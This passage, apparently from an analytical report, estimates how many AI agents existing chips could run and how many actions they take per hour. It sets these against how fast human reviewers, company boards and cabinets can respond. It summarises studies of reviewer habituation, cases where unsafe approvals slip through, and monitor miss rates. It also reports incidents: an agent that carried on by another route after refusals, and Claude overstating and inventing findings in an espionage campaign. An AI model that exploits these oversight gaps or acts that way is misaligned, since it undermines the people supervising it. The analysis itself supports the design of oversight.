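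Dividing 19 trillion tokens by the 240,000 a person thinks in an eight-hour day gives about 80 million workers. In measurements, GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a working day's worth of software tasks, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers instead. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is near the middle of the task-based range, so it relies heavily on one kind of work, software.

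Epoch AI checked its figure of 19 trillion tokens a day against the 35 trillion that Google reported. The check is weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI later judged that Google's totals very likely include tokens the models read as well as those they write. If Google's models read eight tokens for each one they write, they write only about 4 trillion of the 35 trillion.

Epoch AI's brain method uses the same chips but ignores the text. OpenAI's usable computing came to about 10²⁵ operations a day, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ per second. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, that equals about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. This is 70 times smaller than Epoch AI's main estimate of 7 million, though Epoch AI describes it as about 500 times smaller.

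The brain method gives a lower number because today's models use far fewer operations per token than a brain does, 120 to 1,200 times fewer by Erdil's figures. Its inputs are also uncertain. Some researchers prefer 10¹⁴ operations per second for the brain, which would multiply the count by ten. Chips that run all day also work three times as many hours as an employee, which would triple it. The method suits a hypothetical system that needs as much computing as a person, but counting tokens is better for existing models, whose computing needs are known.

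Dean also counts tokens, but for an imagined company in 2027, starting from how fast its chips could read a model's weights. The quarterly table in the AI 2027 supplement lists 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second early in the year and 600,000 at 430 by the end. The summary gives about a million copies at about 670 tokens per second for the end of the year. Total throughput at year-end is therefore 258 million tokens per second in the table and about 670 million in the summary, and Dean does not explain why the second is 2.6 times the first. At Korba's rate, these throughputs correspond to about 31 million and 79 million human-equivalent workers.

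| Estimate | Whose chips | Count | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Developer of the first human-level AI | Several hundred million copies for a year | None |
| Steinhardt | Developer of a leading model in 2030 | 1.8 million work-years | 0.4 to 10 million |
| Davidson | OpenAI, with GPT-4 | 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second | None |
| Dean, quarterly table | Leading company, 2027 | 300,000 to 600,000 copies at 230 to 430 tokens per second | None |
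| Dean, summary | Leading company, end of 2027 | About 1 million copies at about 670 tokens per second | None |
| Epoch AI, tokens | OpenAI, with GPT-5 | 7 million workers | 400,000 to about 300 million |
| Epoch AI, brain | OpenAI, with GPT-5 | About 100,000 workers | None |

### Workers the world's chips could support

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that world capacity is 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second, which allows us to update the 7 million figure. The estimate is based on Kimi K2.6, which scores about as high on Epoch AI's index of ability as GPT-5 did in August 2025, so GPT-5's token use is a fair guide to how many tokens a worker's job would take.

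GPT-5's 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day (28,800 seconds) come to 28 to 278 tokens per second. Dividing the chips' capacity by these rates gives the number of human-equivalent workers they could support at once.

| Prompt length | Output tokens per second | Workers at 278 tokens per second | Workers at 28 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 72 million | 720 million |
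| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 22 million | 216 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 1.8 million | 18 million |

The highest figure is 400 times the lowest. Prompt length accounts for a factor of 40, because a model has more to process for each token it generates when the preceding text is longer. The number of tokens GPT-5 needs for an hour's work accounts for the other factor of 10.

The top of the range is unlikely for agents because they have long prompts. The two lower rows, which span about 2 million to about 200 million workers, fit their work better.

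Chips can run 24 hours a day instead of eight, so over a whole day they could do the work of 5.4 million to 2.2 billion employees. Epoch AI's 7 million already includes this factor, because it divides 24 hours of output by an eight-hour working day. The newest NVIDIA chips make up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so the totals would be 2.5 times as large if the rest performed equally well. But Epoch AI guesses that the strongest commercial models are considerably larger than Kimi K2.6, which would lower the count, and many of the chips are already busy serving customers or training new models.

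Seven million workers is a small number compared with the world's working population, which is roughly a hundred times larger or more, but it is very large for a single field. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 10,000 staff combined, and not all of them do research.

### How many agents people run today

Actual parallel use is much smaller than the chips could support. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than humans worked. The August figure equals 24.8 hours of agent running time per human workday, or about one agent running day and night or three running during office hours.

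Use has grown quickly since. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's figure for October was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers had daily peaks of at least four agents at once. The October workday figure and the earlier one may count people differently, so their ratio is only a rough guide to growth. Heavy parallel use is less common outside OpenAI. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that somewhat more than 10% of Codex users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week.

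An agent-workday measures running time, and an agent can run for eight hours without producing anything useful. In October, OpenAI's agents, working without human intervention, finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In the months up to July, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

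A survey of 101 people, which OpenAI published with the October figures, gives a rough way to convert the agents' running time into human work. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the strongest agents. If that is an even trade, six people with agents do as much as ten without, so the agents add two-thirds of a person for each researcher. Spread over 5.7 agent-workdays, that makes each agent-workday worth about an eighth of a person's day. The answers are guesses about a hypothetical, and the calculation mixes a median with an average, but the result suggests that running time overstates the agents' contribution several times over.

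OpenAI itself expects research progress to lag behind these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Dean built a similar limit into the 2027 scenario, where the imagined company uses only 6% of its computing to run AI researchers because running more would leave too few chips for their experiments.

### What extra copies do to a job

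Extra copies help most with independent pieces of work, such as the 1,000 insurance claims in the earlier example. Steinhardt adds that the pieces should need little data that is slow or costly to collect, and that each should either be small enough for the model to do reliably or have results that a program can check. Mathematical proofs meet these conditions. Much hacking does too, because inspecting one target for one kind of weakness is separate from inspecting the next, and an attacker finds out quickly whether an intrusion worked.

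Copies do not help in the same way when each step depends on the result of the previous one, as in the 1,000-step investigation. If an agent has to run 200 commands in order, a copy assigned to the second command cannot start until the first is done.

Copies can work ahead to some extent by preparing for several possible results. If every command has four possible results, four copies can each prepare the next step for one of them, and the agent uses the one that fits. Preparing two steps ahead takes 4 + 16 = 20 copies, and three steps ahead takes 84. Each further step roughly quadruples the number of copies needed but saves only about as much time as the step before, so even millions of copies could prepare only about ten steps ahead. When only part of a job can be split among copies, the part that has to run in order sets the job's minimum length.

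When an AI system fails, running more copies usually spreads the damage over more targets in a given time. The failure ends sooner only if the damage consists of separate pieces. A thousand agents could empty a thousand bank accounts in the time one agent takes to empty one, but they could not much shorten an intrusion in which each step depends on the previous discovery.

Copies can also pool what they learn. Since they share the same weights, a developer can combine the training updates from many copies and apply the result to all of them. Steinhardt estimated that a million copies learning in parallel at human speed would gain about 2,500 years of experience in a day (a million days is closer to 2,700 years). The copies would need to encounter different situations, because repeating the same experience adds little.

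### Errors that copies share

Identical weights also give copies the same weaknesses. Copies that read the same text compute the same probabilities for the next token, so if a misleading instruction makes the wrong step the most likely one for one copy, it does so for all of them. Two copies with the same task still rarely write exactly the same text, because the software usually draws each token at random from those probabilities.

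Going by METR's results for GPT-5, out of 30 tasks of around two hours, the model would always solve about ten, always fail about ten and have mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has an even chance of success, one copy solves 15 of the 30 on average. If ten copies try every task, at least one of them almost certainly solves each mixed task, so the total rises to 20, but the last ten stay unsolved however many copies try. If each attempt instead had an independent 50% chance on every task, ten copies would solve practically all 30. Even the gain from 15 to 20 depends on someone recognising a right answer among the ten.

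The same problem makes copies less useful for checking each other's work. Suppose an agent makes a kind of mistake that a reviewer misses 10% of the time. Two reviewers who err independently would both miss it 1% of the time. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, both would miss it about 5.3% of the time (5% from the blind spot and 0.3% by coincidence). If all the misses are shared, the second reviewer adds nothing. A reviewer built on a different company's model should share fewer blind spots, though models trained on similar text may still share some.

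Shared errors also affect when failures happen. Suppose 1,000 firms each use an agent to pay invoices, and each agent has a 1% chance of going wrong on any day. If the agents err independently, about ten firms have a problem on a typical day, and more than 25 very rarely do. If the agents are copies with a common flaw, and something triggers it on 1% of days, nothing happens for months and then all 1,000 fail together. The average number of failures is the same, but banks and regulators that could handle ten cases a day might be unable to handle a thousand. Recovery may be simpler, however, because a single correction from the developer would repair every copy.

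## How many actions do AI agents take in an hour, and how many can people review?

How much harm flawed copies do before a correction reaches them depends partly on how fast each copy acts. An agent alternates between generating text and waiting for a tool, so if it takes one action each time round this loop, its rate is

actions per hour = 3,600 ÷ (seconds generating + seconds waiting).

Suppose an agent writes 500 tokens before each action and its tool takes 2 seconds to respond. At 100 tokens per second, each action takes 5 + 2 = 7 seconds, so the agent completes about 514 an hour. At 1,000 tokens per second, each action takes 2.5 seconds, so the agent completes 1,440 an hour. Generating tokens ten times faster allows only 2.8 times as many actions, and even with instant generation, the 2-second tool response would limit the agent to 1,800 an hour (3,600 ÷ 2).

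| Wait per action | Actions per hour at 100 tokens per second | Actions per hour at 1,000 tokens per second | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 706 | 6,000 | 8.5 times |
| 2 seconds | 514 | 1,440 | 2.8 times |
| 17 seconds | 164 | 206 | 1.3 times |
| 30 seconds | 103 | 118 | 1.1 times |

An agent may also have to wait for a person. If it has to ask permission and its user takes half a minute to answer, the bottom row applies, and a faster model hardly helps.

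### What coding agents do in practice

Most measurements come from programming agents because they keep detailed logs. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 43 developers who used Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in their daily work between September 2025 and June 2026. The agents made 432,510 tool calls in 2,783 hours of work on requests, or about 155 actions an hour.

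The average round of the loop took 28.3 seconds, with 11.5 seconds spent generating tokens and 16.8 running tools. That makes 127 rounds an hour. Because an agent sometimes calls several tools at once, averaging 1.2 calls per round, the formula gives 153 actions an hour, close to the measured figure. The average round produced about 523 tokens (187 million tokens ÷ 357,161 rounds), so the 500 tokens in the example is realistic.

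A typical round is much quicker than the average one. The median was 4.9 seconds of generating and 0.1 seconds in tools, or about 720 rounds an hour. The averages are high because calls lasting more than a minute, though only 4% of all calls, made up 85% of the time spent in tools. Agents therefore tend to work in bursts, taking dozens of quick actions and then waiting a long time for something like a test.

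Cutting generation time tenfold would shorten the average round from 28.3 seconds to about 18, so an agent could complete 1.6 times as many rounds in the same time. In a burst of median rounds, it could complete about 8.5 times as many. Both estimates are somewhat optimistic because generation time includes a delay before the first token, which Zhu and colleagues estimate at about 3 seconds per round for Codex.

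The rate in the same logs is much lower when idle time is included. Developers left sessions open while they read, thought or went home, and waiting for a person took up 92% of the total time. Over an average session of 8.2 hours, the agents took about 12 actions an hour. Capping each idle gap at one hour raises the rate to about 56. The figure of 155 is the right one for an agent left to work alone, but it comes from one group of developers who mostly build and test software systems. An agent that books freight or answers customers would use other tools and wait for different things.

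People usually leave agents alone for only a short time. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. At 155 actions an hour, an agent takes about 116 actions in 45 minutes without user input. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, agents took around 10 actions per instruction on average and sometimes over 100. They took about 5 per instruction for users who knew little about the task and about 12 for experts.

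Fleets of agents are harder to compare because their operators publish results rather than counts of actions. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a post from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a system of thousands of agents that ran for a week and wrote most of a web browser. Plushcap's summary of the post gives a peak of around 1,000 commits (saved sets of code changes) an hour. At that rate, a person who spent one minute on each commit would need almost 17 hours to look through one hour's output.

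### The rates in AI-run attacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the best-known estimate of how fast agents act when doing harm, a sustained "multiple operations per second". In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it considers Chinese state-sponsored, using Claude Code against about 30 organisations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that activity peaked at thousands of requests.

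Anthropic did not publish an exact rate. Two operations per second would be 7,200 an hour, about as many as 46 coding agents would perform at 155 an hour each. The group ran many instances against several targets at once, so this rate is for the whole campaign, not a single instance. The peak may also have been short, since 5,000 requests at that rate would take only 42 minutes. Some accounts exaggerate the rate. LexisNexis, for example, reports "thousands of requests per second", which confuses the number of requests with their rate and overstates it about a thousandfold.

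The people running the campaign reviewed very little. In one phase Anthropic describes, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, the AI worked for two to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. Comparing the low ends of each pair of ranges, and then the high ends, gives 18 to 30 minutes of AI work for each minute of human attention. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, so the attackers had to check its results, which slowed them down.

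In August, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that one campaign had sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes, or about 1,670 per second. This later figure is far higher, but it counts requests to models, which any simple program can send in bulk, so it does not show how quickly an agent acts.

### What the 27-second and 22-second figures time

Two other short times often appear in arguments about the speed of AI. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites "AI-enabled lateral movement in 27 seconds" and hand-offs between attackers in 22 seconds to argue that people cannot intervene against AI agents in time. The original reports do not support this use of either number.

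The 27-second figure is a breakout time, the time between an intruder first gaining access and moving to another system. It was the fastest CrowdStrike observed in 2025. The average for criminal groups was 29 minutes, which CrowdStrike calls a 65% increase in speed over 2024, implying about 48 minutes that year. The company believes AI is speeding up attacks in general, but it did not say that the intruders in the 27-second case used it.

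The 22-second figure comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, explains that one criminal group often breaks in and then passes its access to a second group, which does the serious damage. The median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly prepares everything for the second during the break-in. The short time reflects advance planning and cooperation, and doesn't require anyone to think quickly. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, this division of labour appeared in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. In another summary, Mandiant says only that the hand-off "sometimes occurs in less than 30 seconds".

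Kutscher adds that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year breaches directly resulted from AI, and that most still come from human and systemic failures. The median time intruders spent in a network before detection rose from 11 days to 14. The two hand-off times show that attackers could outpace a human response before AI played much part. But for an organisation that takes two weeks to notice an intruder, a hand-off of eight hours would be just as bad as one of 22 seconds.

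### How long it takes to review one action

The usual safeguard against a mistaken agent is to make it ask before it acts. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how long people take to answer and how often they answer correctly. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers into four groups and asked each person to approve or refuse 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Some violations were visible in the request itself, while others could be recognized only from earlier steps. For example, an agent might ask to send an auditor a harmless-looking file that it built from data the user had told it not to share.

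Each group saw a different amount of information. The hourly figures in the table divide 3,600 by the median time per decision.

| What reviewers saw | Median seconds per decision | Decisions per hour | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 | 221 | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact action | 23.4 | 154 | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 | 93 | 32.5% | 87.5% |
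| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 33.2 | 108 | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Reviewers who had more to read took longer and let fewer unsafe requests through. Arranging the facts better seemed to save time and improve decisions. But with 20 people in each group, the difference in unsafe approvals between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even the best group approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

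Nobody could keep up these hourly rates all day. Sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and the median doesn't reflect how long the hardest cases took. The volunteers also had conditions that favour careful work, since they had nothing else to do and half of the requests were unsafe. In ordinary use, most requests are harmless and the reviewer is trying to finish a job.

In another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions that an agent asked them about, depending on the setup. The rate was highest among people who had written their own rules in advance, but they saw only the requests that their rules had not settled. In the initial sample of 94 people, the rules blocked 25 percentage points more overreach than asking each time did.

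### What happens as the approvals pile up

Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also tested how many dangerous commands people catch. According to Hyrax's account of the results, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall as the session went on.

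An agent that took 155 actions an hour and asked for approval each time would make its fiftieth request in under 20 minutes. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was letting the classifier replace manual approval by default on most of its plans, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Even if the classifier is worse than reported, it could still do better than tired human reviewers.

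Attention also seems to fall over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the same period. The agents improved during 2025, so their code may have deserved more approval, and the study has no direct measure of quality. But reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests that they were looking less closely.

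The median time between a submission and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Most of the increase is probably waiting time, because people who write fewer comments are unlikely to be reading for three times as long. A review that arrives 13 hours later can still keep bad code out of a product, but it can't prevent an action the agent has already taken.

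Many people stop reviewing altogether. Practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) gave time pressure, fatigue and too much information as reasons. One had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do. Amplifying, which tracks public software projects, found no review on GitHub for 93% of the accepted code submissions that Cursor's agent wrote in autumn 2026, though some developers may have checked the code elsewhere.

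Anthropic's usage data suggest a more favourable reading. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, which takes less effort than approving every step but only works while somebody is watching. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review decades of research on automation and argue that supervising a capable system erodes the skill and awareness needed to step in.

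### Actions per reviewer-hour

The key number for supervision is actions per reviewer-hour, or how many actions agents take for each hour people spend reviewing them. If it exceeds what a person can check in an hour, some actions go unchecked or the agents have to wait.

The fourth group in Hossain and colleagues' experiment made 108 decisions an hour. At that rate, one coding agent taking 155 actions an hour would need 1.4 reviewers working without a break. Four agents at once, a daily peak that most OpenAI researchers reached in October, would need 5.7. An operation at the espionage campaign's rate of perhaps 7,200 actions an hour would need about 66. With only a short description to read, one person could just about keep up with one agent, but people in that group approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

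One person can always keep up with an agent that waits for each approval, but the agent works more slowly. At 155 actions an hour, an agent takes about 23 seconds per action. Adding 33 seconds of review brings the total to 56 seconds, or 64 actions an hour, and the person spends 59% of the time reviewing. A faster model could raise the rate to at most 108 an hour, at which point the person would be reviewing constantly. An operator who has paid for a fast model therefore has a strong incentive to drop the approvals.

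Reviewing only irreversible actions would make the workload manageable. In a sample of about a million tool calls by Anthropic's customers, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 155 actions an hour would produce about 1.2 irreversible ones, and a single reviewer could in theory cover 87 agents. Claude made those classifications, and nearly half of the sample was software work, where changes can usually be undone. The share could be much higher for agents that send payments or messages.

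Reviewing only selected actions also makes oversight depend on how well the selector finds violations. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from and flags actions whose combined effect breaks the user's instructions. It caught 89.2% of 120 violations, and blocking the actions it flagged cut one agent's completed violations from 43.3% to 5.0%. People who reviewed only flagged actions would never see the violations the monitor missed, however much time they had.

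## How often do boards and cabinets meet, and how long do they take to decide?

A person who checks an agent's requests one at a time needs about half a minute for each. Larger matters, such as withdrawing a product or cancelling a company's biggest contract, go to a board or cabinet, which mostly decides at meetings that may be weeks apart. People often treat the interval between meetings as the whole decision cycle because it is the easiest part to measure, but it leaves out the time needed to turn a proposal into a decision and to carry that decision out.

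### Company boards

The boards of large American companies meet about seven times a year. Spencer Stuart (2025), an executive-search firm, counted the meetings that 488 companies in the S&P 500 reported in filings from May 2024 to April 2025. The average was 7.1 and the median 6. Individual boards met between 2 and 28 times, and about a third met five times or fewer. The average has fallen from 8.1 in 2015.

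An average of 7.1 meetings a year means one every 51 days (365 ÷ 7.1), and the median board meets every 61 days. Regular meetings are further apart, because the count includes special meetings and telephone calls. Korn Ferry's *Meeting Less, Talking More?* lists the usual reasons for extra meetings, among them wars, investigations, mergers and the sudden departure of a chief executive. Arthur Cox's *US Listed Companies Update December 2025* (2025), a survey of Irish companies listed in the United States, likewise found that unscheduled meetings depend heavily on mergers and financing. The board that met 28 times, or about every 13 days, was therefore probably dealing with something unusual.

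Board committees do much of the detailed work. Audit committees met 8.1 times on average, compensation committees 5.6 times and nominating committees 4.7 times. A matter involving AI might belong more naturally with a science and technology committee, which only 18% of the boards had, or a risk committee, which only 11% had.

Directors spend much more time on board work than the meetings take. In a survey by Spencer Stuart (2024), directors of public companies reported an average of 242 hours a year and directors of private companies 148, including preparation, travel and conversations outside meetings. The public company average is about 30 eight-hour days, in the middle of the 20 to 40 days that most respondents gave in Egon Zehnder's *Time Commitment*. These figures are rough. An earlier Spencer Stuart survey found an average of 321 hours for public company directors, but that came from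 95 people who answered a follow-up, and it covered only their most complex board. In the 2024 survey, 70% of directors thought their hours had gone up, although the average was lower than in the earlier survey.

Most directors (74%) thought their meetings were long enough, but 41% wanted more discussion of AI. Some complained that management's presentations filled the agenda and that important matters came up only in the closed session at the end, when people had flights to catch. These are the directors' impressions, and nobody timed the agenda items.

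### How long a problem waits for a meeting

If a body meets every T days and a problem is equally likely to reach it at any time between meetings, the average wait for the next meeting is T ÷ 2 days. That is about 45 days for quarterly meetings, 23 for eight meetings a year and 3.5 for weekly ones.

Unequal gaps make the average wait longer, because a problem is more likely to arise during a long gap than a short one. The chance that it falls in a particular gap is the length of that gap divided by the length of all the gaps together, and the average wait within the gap is half its length. Multiplying the two and adding up over all the gaps gives

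expected wait = mean of the squared intervals ÷ (2 × mean interval).

If a board spaces six meetings a year evenly, the expected wait is 30 days. Suppose instead that it meets quarterly and holds two extra meetings, one and two weeks after the spring meeting, to discuss a takeover. The gaps are then 91, 91, 91, 7, 7 and 77 days. Their squares add up to 30,870, and dividing by twice the total of 364 days gives an expected wait of about 42 days, only three days shorter than with quarterly meetings alone. Because boards tend to cluster special meetings in this way, dividing the year by Spencer Stuart's counts will usually understate the wait.

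Holidays also lengthen the wait. If a cabinet meets every week except during a six-week summer break, the average wait for its next meeting is 5.5 days instead of 3.5.

Waits also vary widely around the average. If meetings are held every T days, the chance that a problem lasting d days is over before the next meeting is 1 − d ÷ T, as long as d is less than T. The last column of the table gives this chance for a problem lasting five days, which is how long the invented purchasing agent took to use up its company's credit.

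| Meetings a year | Interval in days | Expected wait in days | Chance that five days pass without a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91 | 45 | 95% |
| 6 (median S&P 500 board) | 61 | 30 | 92% |
| 7.1 (average S&P 500 board) | 51 | 26 | 90% |
| 8 | 46 | 23 | 89% |
| 52 | 7 | 3.5 | 29% |

This assumes that problems arise independently of the meeting schedule, which isn't always true. If a board approves a new system on Tuesday and the system goes wrong on Wednesday, the problem waits almost the full interval between meetings.

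### Meetings outside the timetable

The formula applies to a body that always keeps to its timetable. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates for the US central bank, has kept good records of how often it departs from its timetable. The Federal Reserve's *Meeting calendars, statements, and minutes (2021-2027)* lists eight regular meetings a year "and other meetings as needed". In 2026 the gaps between its decision days are all 42 or 49 days, so the expected wait is 22.9 days, almost the same as if the gaps were equal.

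For years, this timetable hardly limited how soon the rate could change, because the Chairman could act alone. Of the 55 changes to the target rate between 1987 and 1994, the Chairman made 48 between meetings without a formal conference call, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Codification of an FOMC Procedure* (2001). Starting in February 1994, the committee made 19 of the next 22 changes at regular meetings and the other three after a teleconference. A rule adopted in 2000 still lets the Chairman order a change in exceptional circumstances, after consulting the members if feasible.

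The FOMC thus gave up some speed on purpose. One benefit, the St. Louis Fed article explains, is that markets can better predict when the rate will change. Delegation shortens the wait most when one person can act without asking, which also gives colleagues the least chance to object.

FRED Blog's *Unexpected changes to the benchmark U.S. interest rate* counts 184 FOMC meetings in the 20 years to early 2020, 30 of them unscheduled. Most of the unscheduled meetings left the rate unchanged, and seven of the period's 54 rate changes (13%) followed one. In the years when the Chairman acted alone, 87% of rate changes came between meetings.

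In March 2020 the committee used the procedure twice in two weeks. On 3 March it cut the rate by half a point because of the coronavirus, the first cut between meetings since 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A brief history of the Federal Reserve’s emergency rate shifts* (2020). On 15 March, a Sunday, it cut the rate by a full point. The next regular meeting was due to end on 18 March, so the two cuts came 15 days and 3 days early.

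If a body can call itself together like this, its timetable sets only an upper limit on the wait. The actual wait depends on how soon somebody decides the matter is worth a call, so noticing the problem and passing it up take a larger share of the decision cycle. Formal emergency powers can set an even shorter limit.

### Cabinets and their committees

Cabinets meet far more often than boards, but some governments keep the figures secret. In April 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked how many times the National Security Council's resilience sub-committee had met since July 2024. The minister replied that, by long-established precedent, governments do not normally share how often cabinet committees meet (Parallel Parliament, *National Security Council*, 2026). An earlier minister, Lord Williams of Mostyn, had defended the practice, telling Parliament that the number and length of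 meetings do not measure a government's success (Hansard, 2002). He added that ministers also met in 52 cabinet committees and many ad hoc groups. In a later Hansard answer he argued that publishing the dates would invite speculation.

Civil servants have counted ministers' meetings. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's catalogue entry for *Cabinet* describes a minute comparing the number of meetings in 1980 with 1978, and records that Thatcher was pleased with the fall. The Foundation's entry for a later review describes meetings as still declining, excluding those about the Falklands crisis. Counts from crisis years therefore overstate how often ministers normally meet.

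The public has to rely on recollections for how often the British cabinet meets and for how long. Ferdinand Mount, in a book review for The Spectator, writes that Tony Blair held only "30-odd" cabinet meetings a year, none longer than 45 minutes. At 35 meetings, that is at most about 26 hours a year.

Other governments are more open. The Australian cabinet met 35 times and its National Security Committee 57 times in the 258 days from 1 July 2014 to 15 March 2015, according to a reply to a senator's question, published by the Parliament of Australia. The Cayman Islands Government's *Cabinet Office Publications* lists nine cabinet meetings between 2 September and 28 October 2026, one every Wednesday. The government published a summary of each meeting nine days later, but it did not publish the summary of a National Security Council meeting held on 12 March until 16 September.

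Smaller committees can go months without meeting. Ireland's cabinet committee on national security met on 9 November 2017 and next on 8 February 2018, and had not met again by 11 July, according to replies in Dáil Éireann (2018), the lower house of the Irish parliament. The gaps were 91 days and at least 153 days, so the formula gives an expected wait of at least 65 days.

| Body | Period | Meetings | Average interval in days | Expected wait in days |
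|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian National Security Committee | July 2014 to March 2015 | 57 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Cayman Islands cabinet | September and October 2026 | 9 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Australian cabinet | July 2014 to March 2015 | 35 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| British cabinet under Blair | One year | 30-odd | About 10 | About 5 |
| Irish cabinet committee on national security | November 2017 to July 2018 | 2 | At least 122 | At least 65 |

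Except in the Irish row, the waits assume even spacing, so they are minimums.

Irish ministers had other ways to talk, so the Irish figure doesn't mean that a security emergency in 2018 would have gone undiscussed for two months. The Taoiseach (the prime minister) told Dáil Éireann (2019) that there had been 32 cabinet committee meetings since he took office about two years earlier, and that important matters did not depend entirely on them. In Pakistan, the research group PILDAT found that the prime minister convened the National Security Council once in a year but met the army chief 25 times, five of them one-on-one. The council's meetings therefore greatly understate how often the two men met, which was about every two weeks. Relying on such meetings may have a drawback, because the defence minister attended only three of the 25.

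Cabinets also deal with many items in one meeting. In four earlier years for which the Parliament of Australia gives figures, the cabinet and its committees held between 135 and 196 meetings a year and produced between 780 and 1,524 formal records of decisions, called minutes. That is six to eight per meeting. If a meeting as short as Blair's had to deal with that many items, each would get about six minutes.

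### From first paper to decision

Work on a proposal starts long before it reaches the agenda, so six minutes of discussion may follow months of preparation. The proposal also often has to go through several bodies in turn. For these reasons, nobody can work out the time from first paper to approval by counting meetings. In Finland, ministerial committees and working groups review a large majority of issues before the cabinet does, according to Sustainable Governance Indicators' *How effectively do ministerial or cabinet committees coordinate cabinet proposals?*.

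Each extra stage of approval can add its own wait. Suppose a proposal must go through a company's audit committee, which meets 8.1 times a year, and then its board, which meets 7.1 times. If the two calendars are unrelated, the expected waits are 23 and 26 days, or about 48 days in total (figures are rounded). If the committee meets the day before the board, most of the second wait disappears. If the board asks for more information and postpones the decision to its next meeting, that adds a full interval of 51 days, more than both waits together.

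Deadlines for papers also add time. Australia's Federal Executive Council, which advises the Governor-General, considered between 12 and 27 papers at a typical meeting, and officials had papers ready two working days ahead in 90 to 99% of cases. A problem that comes up inside those two days may have to wait for the next meeting.

A decision can also be made before the meeting that records it. The Institute for Government's *Cabinet committees*, an explainer from a British think tank, describes how ministers often agree to a proposal by "writing round" to each other without meeting. It quotes the former minister John Healey, who recalled very few committees making decisions that had not essentially been prepared in advance. David Hanson, another former minister, remembered that "really the decisions were being made somewhere else". Two former Conservative ministers gave a more favourable account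 in the Commission on Political Power's *Commission meeting with Rt Hon Dominic Grieve KC*. They recalled that committees received papers beforehand and had real discussions that changed policies, although they never took a vote.

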